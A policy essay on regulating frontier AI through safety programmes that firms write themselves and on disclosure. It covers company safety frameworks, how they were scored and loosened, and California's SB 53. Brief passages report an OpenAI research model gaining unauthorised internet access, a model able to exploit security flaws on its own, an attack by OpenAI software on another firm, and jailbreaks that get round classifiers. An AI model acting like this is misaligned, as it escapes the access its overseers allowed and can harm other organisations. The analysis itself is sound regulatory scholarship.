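# Regulating AI through safety programmes that developers write and disclose in advance, and whether firms then compete on safety

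## How safety programmes written by firms differ from fixed rules

Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse the risks of its own operations, write a plan to control them and follow the plan. The state sets the aim but lets the firm choose the precautions. Governments in several countries have long regulated food processors, chemical plants, mines and railways this way. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now use largely the same method for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They combine it with disclosure regulation, which requires a firm to publish information and relies on customers, investors, journalists and rivals to act on it.

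Coglianese and Lazer (2003) gave the method its name in *Management-Based Regulation*. They noted that its uses in different industries seem to have arisen independently, under labels such as "enforced self-regulation". A firm's compliance programme is the plan, procedures, tests and records it builds to meet a broadly worded duty. An AI developer's safety framework is its published document on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them.

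Letting firms write their own safety programmes allows a legislature to act before anyone in government knows how to make the product safe. But firms may set themselves easy obligations. Publishing the programmes might reduce that risk if firms that can see each other's safety work try to outdo it, or it might only show them how little their rivals can do without consequences.

### One duty written four ways

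A legislature that wants to stop AI models from helping anyone make a biological weapon could write the legal duty in at least four ways.

A prescriptive rule specifies the precaution a developer must take. It might require a developer to remove from its training data every document on a government list of methods for making pathogens more dangerous. To write the list, the regulator has to know which documents matter and whether removing them makes the model safer. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) doubt that outsiders know this yet. They say that removing problematic data can help, but that nobody understands the full range of risks in a dataset and standard-setting bodies may not have access to the data. Compliance is easy to check, because an inspector can search for the listed documents. But it depends only on whether those documents have been removed,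 so a developer can break the rule by leaving in one that made no difference to the model, or follow the rule and still have a model that can help someone make a weapon.

A performance standard sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the firm. For AI, it might require a model to refuse at least 99 per cent of the requests in a government test, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A firm would breach the standard if its model scored below that threshold. The regulator does not need to know how to build a safe model, but it does need a test whose scores track the real danger, because it can hardly wait for attacks and count them. Schuett and colleagues think standard-setting bodies could set targets of this kind for resistance to jailbreaks. However, scores depend on how hard the testers try, because finding out what a model can do takes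 skilled prompting, extra tools and further training, and the developer's own staff usually do this best. Firms can also design models to score well on the test without making them safer, and Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel-emissions scandal as an example of such gaming.

A management-based duty would require the developer to work out how its model could help someone make such a weapon, write a plan to address that risk, carry it out, and keep the analysis current. The safety frameworks that Schuett and colleagues describe typically name the capabilities that call for extra safeguards, set out those safeguards, and commit the company to test for the capabilities and to pause if it cannot put the safeguards in place. The regulator has to know what a competent analysis looks like, but it doesn't have to know the right answer. It can check that a plan exists, covers the required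 headings and matches the firm's records.

A firm can breach a duty to write and follow a safety programme by having no plan, having a bad one, or ignoring a good one. A bad plan is the hardest case because judging it requires an adequacy standard, an outside minimum that the firm's programme must meet. Without one, a developer can comply fully by promising "appropriate" precautions and taking a few. Some laws do not require firms to follow their plans at all. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe a 1989 Massachusetts law that requires firms to study their use of toxic chemicals, plan reductions and have an authorised planner certify the plan, but lets them decide whether to carry it out.

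A disclosure duty would require the developer to publish, before release, the results of its biological-risk tests and a description of its safeguards. To write this rule, the regulator needs to know only what information readers need. Schuett and colleagues think reporting duties can already be quite specific, because the relevant categories of information are fairly clear and companies have commercial reasons to hold information back. Anyone can check whether the report is complete and on time, but checking whether it is true requires access to the firm's records. A developer would breach the duty by leaving out required information, publishing late or making a false statement. If it truthfully reported that its model gives detailed help to weapon-makers, it would still have met the duty, and any reduction in risk would depend on who read the report and what they did.

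### The means-and-ends grid

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 report on safety rules for high-hazard industries, sorts duties by two questions. Does the law command an action (means) or a result (ends)? And does it aim at one contributor to the harm (which the report calls "micro") or at the whole problem ("macro")? The weapons example fits in like this:

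| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Prescriptive rule: remove the listed documents | Performance standard: refuse 99 per cent of the test requests |
| Broad | Management-based duty: analyse the weapons risk, write a plan, follow it | General duty or liability: do not contribute to an attack, and pay if you do |

The National Academies classify disclosure by its purpose rather than giving it a category of its own. Publishing is a narrow means when the aim is to inform the public, and a broad means when the aim is to make the firm notice and deal with its own contribution to the problem. Coglianese and Lazer class disclosure with the second aim as an elementary form of management-based regulation. The AI laws pursue both aims, so a published safety framework could fail at one and succeed at the other.

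None of the four duties falls in the bottom right-hand cell. Liability for oil spills belongs there, as does the general duty in US workplace law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. Such laws target the harm directly, but they work by punishing firms afterwards, and firms may believe the accident will never happen or count on bankruptcy to limit what they pay. The National Academies' committee thought that relying on such laws alone could be unacceptable where the harm may be catastrophic. A biological attack is a very clear example of such harm.

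The grid also clears up two confusions about management-based regulation. People often contrast it with "prescriptive" rules, but it also prescribes a good deal, since it specifies how managers must manage. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) warns that people also mislabel such rules "performance-based", though a firm can satisfy them without reaching any particular level of safety. The second confusion matters more for AI, because a legislator who hears that a law is performance-based may assume that someone is measuring performance.

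Regulators rarely use only one of the four types of rule. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, another chapter of the same report, covers pipelines and offshore oil in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway, and finds all four types in use. Regulators usually combine management-system rules with narrow rules aimed at particular hazards. For example, the US Department of Agriculture requires meat plants to write their own food-safety plans and also sets limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*.

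### Principles, rules and who writes the detail

How specific a legal duty is and who writes its details are separate questions, though debates about AI law often treat the choice between principles and rules as a choice between companies and government. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, while "no faster than 70 miles per hour" is a rule. A state can require only that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" and leave a company to set an exact limit, such as a test score above which it will not release a model. If the law then holds the company to that limit, the company has written a precise legal rule.

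Two American laws under which firms write their own plans differ widely in how specific they are. Massachusetts asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists the situations for which a plant must have written instructions, including first start-up, emergency shutdown and restarting after an emergency, and sets how often staff need refresher training. According to Coglianese and Lazer, vague criteria leave inspectors unable to judge firms without being arbitrary, and some inspectors may interpret the ambiguity in a firm's favour, but exact criteria remove the flexibility that justified this approach.

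Schuett and colleagues separate the question of how specific a duty should be from the question of who should write the detail. The first depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour reduces it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the firms' interests match the public's. The second depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose interests fit the goal, and whether the body that delegates the task can supervise the one that receives it. Applying these criteria to nine safety practices, they favour fairly exact duties for reporting and loose ones for safety frameworks and dangerous-capability tests.

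Their overall advice is to begin with principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers interpret them, and urgently build up government expertise. As part of this monitoring, regulators could require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, before release. They might even have permanent desks in developers' offices. As good practice settles and regulators become more capable, the law should move towards rules.

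Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven stated assumptions. They assume that risks are changing and poorly understood, that safety practices are young, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, that regulators lack expertise and information, and that regulators can nonetheless judge a company's practices more easily than they can specify them. The last assumption is that these companies are rich enough to live with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects some of these assumptions may reasonably want more rules sooner. They also acknowledge that the divergence in incentives can count for or against rules, since a firm that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may well game a rule.

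The weak spot is the timing, because whether "practice has settled and regulators are ready" is a matter of degree, and firms that prefer loose duties can always say the moment has not come. Regulation also does not always move from loose duties to detailed rules. American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. But nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, because the technology came from the military, and nobody thinks AI regulators know more than AI developers.

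### The case for letting firms write the programme

Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulating a firm's own planning may be the best option when neither performance standards nor prescriptive rules are suitable. Performance standards work where the government can measure results cheaply. Prescriptive rules work where firms have similar operations and stable technology, so that one precaution suits them all. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argue that AI meets neither condition. They compare regulating firms' planning to keeping a dog on a leash, which gives the dog room to explore but protects people only while somebody holds the other end.

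The argument for letting firms write their own safety programmes starts from the premise that they know more than regulators. A plant's staff know which machine tends to fail and who skips the checklist. AI developers employ most of the relevant experts and have unpublished information about which testing techniques work on their own models. Delegation lets the people with this knowledge make the decisions. It may also improve compliance, since managers tend to find their own rules more reasonable than the government's.

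But a firm that knows about a hazard need not want to write it down. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only a firm's own experts could find are often the ones it can most easily leave out of the plan. Their model shows that it may prefer not to look at all. The firm first decides whether to study its risks, at a cost C. Only afterwards does it learn M, the payoff to itself from acting on what it found. Left alone, it does the study if the expected payoff E(M) exceeds C, and it acts if M turns out to be positive. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that the study finds a change that saves the firm $1 million. Then E(M) is $100,000, and any study cheaper than that is worth doing. Now let the regulator force firms to act on their findings, and add a 10 per cent chance that the study turns up a $2 million precaution that benefits only the public. E(M) becomes

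0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

and the firm does better to stay ignorant.

An AI developer would face the same calculation under a law that required it to halt a release if tests revealed dangerous biological capabilities but let it decide what testing to do. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to act on findings must come with at least some duty to plan. They think firms most often have too little reason of their own to do either, so the regulator has to enforce both duties with penalties that firms expect to pay if they don't comply.

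The next premise is that products differ too much for uniform rules. Fruit juice is a fairly narrow trade, but when the US Food and Drug Administration wrote its safety rule for juice, it observed that no two processors used the same source of ingredients or the same technique in identical facilities. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is far more varied. Systems differ in their architecture, training data and uses, and customers can put a general-purpose model to almost any use they think of, so a single design standard or a uniform test will miss most of what can go wrong.

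That argument is persuasive for AI as a whole but less so for biological weapons at frontier developers. Schuett and colleagues count only a handful of such companies, and these face much the same danger from broadly similar products. Coglianese and Crum themselves allow for narrow rules where the risk is well specified, such as requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. Variety among programmes also makes oversight harder. Government auditors found that meat inspectors did not record repeat violations consistently, and Coglianese and Lazer partly blame the approach itself, because each violation is particular to one plant's plan. If each AI developer picks its own tests and thresholds, outsiders will likewise struggle to work out which developer is safer.

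The premise about speed looks stronger. Schuett and colleagues give an example involving misuse. For several years developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training them on human ratings of their answers. By 2024 research suggested that working directly on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might do better. A law that prescribed the older technique would have required developers to keep using it, whereas a developer can change its own plan in a week.

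However, outside review can lag behind the plans firms write. In 2002, officials in the two largest US meat-inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the food-safety plans they were responsible for. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms might either have to keep old plans until the reviewers caught up, or change their plans and run for years on versions no official had assessed. Freedom to revise also lets a developer drop an expensive commitment as fast as it can adopt a better safeguard.

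All three premises depend on a fourth, that judging a plan is easier than writing a rule. Schuett and colleagues call it "significantly easier", but Coglianese and Lazer end their article with the suspicion that the conditions that stop a government from writing good rules may also stop it from recognising good management. For example, a regulator that knows too little to say how a model should resist misuse may also know too little to see that a developer's plan will fail.

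Meat inspection again gives some evidence, though it is mixed. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant, but they could assess only whether a plant followed its plan, because they lacked the training to judge the plan itself. When the department carried out in-depth reviews at 47 plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and in 42 of those the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. So the department could recognise a bad plan when it sent people with the right training. These reviewers could notice when a plan left out a hazard they already knew about, but they would have missed a hazard known only to the firm.

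A few specialists could read every frontier AI developer's safety plan closely, whereas the federal workplace rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, too many for regulators to read every plan in advance. But AI hazards are less well understood than those in meat, where microbiologists have long known what *Salmonella* does. The list of known AI hazards to check a plan against is still short, and much of it comes from the companies whose plans need checking. Hiring alone will not fix this quickly, because the shortage is more of knowledge than of time. Coglianese and Crum, who favour delegation, say that good results from it are "never guaranteed".

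### What would count as a race to the top

If the law lets each developer decide how much care to take, that decision depends a good deal on what its competitors do. Schuett and colleagues expect that, without regulation, market incentives will push developers to spend too little on safety. For instance, a company that believes the winner will take everything may sacrifice safety to get there first. The hope behind publishing safety frameworks is that competition can also push developers to do more on safety.

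A race to the top is competition that raises actual safety at several firms above what the law requires. It should leave three signs.

A firm can improve its safety documents without improving its practice. If its practice for preventing weapons misuse had improved, outside testers with the same skill and hours would find it harder to get useful help from this year's models than from last year's. A longer biosecurity chapter in the firm's safety framework is not evidence of that improvement.

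One sign that firms compete on safety is that several of them improve their safeguards, since a single careful company may just have careful founders. Firms are competing when they match a rival's safeguards because they would otherwise lose customers, staff or reputation.

The remaining sign that firms are competing on safety is that their level of safety exceeds what the law demands. If every developer adopts a safeguard because a statute requires it, competition is not the cause. This sign is awkward to apply under management-based regulation, where a firm's own plan may become its legal duty, so a developer that keeps to a very strict plan is only obeying the law. The sensible baseline is the least demanding plan the regulator would accept. Where a law has no adequacy standard, that baseline is close to nothing and almost any real safeguard exceeds it, so evidence of competition has to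 come mainly from the other two signs.

In a race to the bottom, firms cut real precautions because their rivals have cut theirs. In paper compliance, firms produce the required documents without changing what they do. Coglianese and Lazer write of planning as a "paper exercise" and of firms that "go through the motions". Published frameworks can get longer and more polished every year while either problem is occurring, so a reader who sees only the frameworks could mistake either one for a race to the top.

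## Voluntary safety frameworks at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Until the second half of 2025, no law in the United States or the European Union required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but several did so anyway. That period offers only a rough test of whether publication alone makes firms compete on safety, because governments were already pressing the companies for promises and the companies could see that laws might follow.

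Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. It hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies and that these would become industry standards or inform laws. In a post explaining the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) described a race to the top as one where companies "are incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". Anthropic also wanted to discipline itself, because staff find it harder to put off a safeguard once the policy makes it a condition of launching a model.

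The theory depends on rivals having a reason to follow, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) suggest two in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. First, when one company commits to a practice, such as using outside auditors, its rivals find it harder to argue that the practice is impractical. Second, companies care about their reputation, particularly where it affects whom they can hire and how regulators treat them.

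### How a safety framework works

A framework is a set of if-then promises. The company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, adds safeguards if a model has it, and decides whether to go ahead. Anthropic's approach to the risk of chemical and biological weapons illustrates each step.

The capability threshold sets how dangerous a model must be before it needs more protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for these weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

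Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold has proved harder than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a model that answers questions well may still be little help to an amateur in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial finishes.

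Anthropic requires safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that cross the lower threshold. Programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and takes security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. It activated these safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic says it also applies the safeguards when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

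The last step is deciding whether to release the model, delay it or stop work on it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. At both companies, insiders judge whether the test was good enough and the safeguards strong enough.

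OpenAI uses two levels of capability. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In September 2026, a model called Astra became the first that OpenAI rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating led to stronger safeguards but did not stop the release. Among these safeguards, OpenAI's new monitoring needed about 20 per cent more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

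### From one company to twelve

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic counts both as evidence for its theory because they were broadly similar to its own policy and came soon after it. It also says that some companies have built bioweapons classifiers like its own.

The later frameworks are weaker evidence of competition on safety. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, a group of AI companies promised to publish frameworks. Stelling and colleagues count twelve that kept the promise: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Most of them published only after governments had asked them to, so a wish to keep up with Anthropic may have played little part.

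Six other developers had made the same promise but not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Two prominent Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed at Seoul nor published a framework.

Chinese companies have made looser promises of their own. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments that seventeen firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. The firms agreed to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. That month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can halt development or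 release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results, so rivals can't see that work and try to do better.

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). A company scores from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, with 0 meaning that its framework doesn't mention the subject. A definite commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

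The overall scores range from 34 per cent for Anthropic and 33 per cent for OpenAI down to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company matching the highest score achieved by any of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Best single company | Every rival's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
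| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

If companies were racing to match each other's commitments, the median would be moving towards the right-hand column. One set of scores can't show movement, but the gap in governance suggests that they aren't. A company can appoint a senior risk officer or involve internal auditors without a scientific breakthrough, and can read how to do it in a rival's framework. Yet only Anthropic described a risk officer's post in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. By contrast, companies may score low on analysing risks partly because some of the methods don't exist yet.

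The scores have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues state themselves. They deliberately chose an ambitious standard for a young field, so a low score does not prove that a company is reckless. They also scored whether a promise exists, not how good it is, so a company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold too high to ever be reached. Some companies may do more than they write down, and others do less. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without the usual testing report, although its framework promised to share such results. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

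Raters disagree on how Google DeepMind and Meta compare. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead because Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's leaves the company more discretion. AI Lab Watch, which looks at conduct more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also places Google DeepMind above Meta in its AI Safety Index. Because the ratings measure different things, a company with a poor score on one can point to another, which weakens the pressure from each.

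### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2025, several companies have loosened their frameworks, and the three best-known developers have all cited what their competitors might do.

Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some precautions do society little good unless everyone takes them. If one company guards its weights closely, for example, thieves can steal an equally capable model from another. Though weaker in this respect, the framework was the only one of the twelve scored by Stelling and colleagues to cover all four of the risks they looked for: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

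OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. The rationale is that such a release would already have raised the danger and reduced what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and judge that lowering its requirements would not add meaningfully to it. It must also announce the change, which rules out secret cuts, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which requires little if the rival has hardly any.

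Anthropic made the largest change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that under the original policy Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that unilateral promise in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

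Anthropic gave three reasons for retreating from its earlier promise. First, tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold, so the company could not make a convincing public case that others should act too. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have kept the promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Retreating openly was better than complying only on paper.

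Anthropic's deeper argument is about collective action. It says that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument has some merit, because the public faces the combined risk from all developers, but every developer can use it. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Each can reason that the other four will release theirs anyway, so its own release adds little risk, and all five models come out. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose when it relies on reasoning of this kind and to get its board's approval if the reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic also says that the situation in which it would have to pause alone "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before having to act on it.

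The remaining promise depends on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor finds a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. This last commitment makes a race to the top part of company policy. The pressure to cut corners is greatest when a competitor with an equally capable model has weak safeguards, but in that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

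Companies have also loosened their frameworks in smaller ways. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it dropped the requirement that its security standard cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the weapons threat at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic lowered the requirement just as it was about to apply. xAI's final framework omitted specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. A month before publishing the final version, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills.

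Changes to these frameworks are hard to judge from outside. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led staff to test often instead of thoroughly. That could be an improvement, a weakening or both. Anthropic does publish a log of its changes with reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and without a log outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or just a weaker commitment.

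Anthropic replaced some of its promises with disclosure. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, as well as a list of safety goals, and publicly grades itself on those goals. It has also promised to say when it thinks one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms. That would give readers more information than most companies offer. But as with any disclosure duty, Anthropic could report that its model was dangerous and still comply with its policy.

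### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI called for stricter practice in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an aspiration because each generation of models brings new abilities, which make it hard to build a case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

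In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into the company's own process and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. This extended the earlier frameworks, which concentrated on release. A model can also do damage while its developer is still training it. OpenAI had recently stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

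The pause shows that a leading developer will halt work even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage. But it is poor evidence of a race to the top, because OpenAI was responding to an incident in its own systems. If other companies now adopt safety cases because OpenAI has them, that will be better evidence. OpenAI also still judges its own arguments, so the value of the change depends on how often a review stops a model from moving forward.

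### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning others of the danger, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

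The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. The Center's own accusations include the removal of the pause promise in February and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

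Anthropic had defended the February change nine months earlier, arguing that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead and saying that it would rather make promises it can keep. The charge of weakening is fair with regard to the pause, but "quietly" is wrong because Anthropic announced the change in a public post that listed what had gone wrong with the old policy.

For the theory of a race to the top, the campaign's choice of target matters more than the wording. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company. So the company with the highest score in SaferAI's study attracted a public campaign, partly for withdrawing a promise that many developers had never made. Such pressure can give companies a reason to keep their promises, and publication only works if reputation has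 some force of this kind. But it can also give cautious rivals a reason to promise less in the first place.

Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion and was the largest ever, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A statement published the day before could hardly have changed that, so the sale is weak evidence of whether investors punish broken safety promises.

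### Whether publication made companies compete

A race to the top should make models safer in practice, at several firms, and beyond what the law requires.

When the law required no safety framework, almost any framework a company adopted went beyond it. Companies still claim to go beyond the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets Californian and European requirements, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from the document it wrote for regulators. Keeping the documents separate lets a company try stricter practices without making each one a legal duty, but it also makes those practices easier to drop.

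Several firms copied one another, mainly in how they structured their frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted Anthropic's scheme of thresholds and safeguards within eight months, and some companies built similar classifiers. Firms were much slower to copy independent checks on their own decisions, even though these are among the easier practices to imitate. When the leading companies referred to rivals in their frameworks, they cited them as reasons to do less as well as to do more.

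The best evidence on actual safety is Anthropic's statement that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to meet its own standard. This and OpenAI's spending on monitoring suggest that a written commitment can change what a company does. But a company could bind itself in this way without any rival watching. Showing that competition had made models safer would require outside tests of successive models from several companies. SaferAI's scores can't replace those tests because they measure what companies promise to do.

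Cost seems to have limited what publication achieved. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which it found it could put in place alone "at reasonable costs", but withdrew its unilateral promise for later safeguards that might cost far more or need government help. It now thinks that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. OpenAI is asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The two companies that scored highest for their voluntary promises are thus both asking for rules that their rivals could not opt out of. These requests are consistent with the record of voluntary promises, although companies can also have selfish reasons to want rules that bind their competitors.

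## California's frontier AI law and its first year

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. These commitments were previously voluntary, but the state's attorney general can now enforce them. The law faced two public tests in its first year, one over the wording of an OpenAI promise and the other over an attack by OpenAI's own software on another company.

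### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a failed bill that state senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the earlier bill as an attempt to prevent catastrophic harms that many experts had warned of. It would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and the committee noted that developers would have had to set up governance programmes before training began. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, developers would also have had to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep a way of shutting the models down.

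OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", and some technology executives dismissed them as science fiction. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* outlined a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 adopted. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that acting early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The state therefore trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the developers' claims. The evidence should also help legislators write better laws later.

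Lawmakers removed much of the oversight from SB 53 before passing it. In July 2025 the Assembly committee described amendments that would have required annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law requires no audits. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and replaced public disclosure of the risks from internal use with confidential summaries.

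Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the bill as a set of "commonsense guardrails" that would protect the public and still encourage innovation. But Newsom has also said that the bill "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules.

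### Who has to do what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those for later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

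| | Every frontier developer | Large developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write it, publish it, follow it, review it yearly |
| Report at release | Intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts | Risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risk from internal use | No duty | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Nothing further |
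| Public statements | No materially false claims about catastrophic risk | No materially false claims about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

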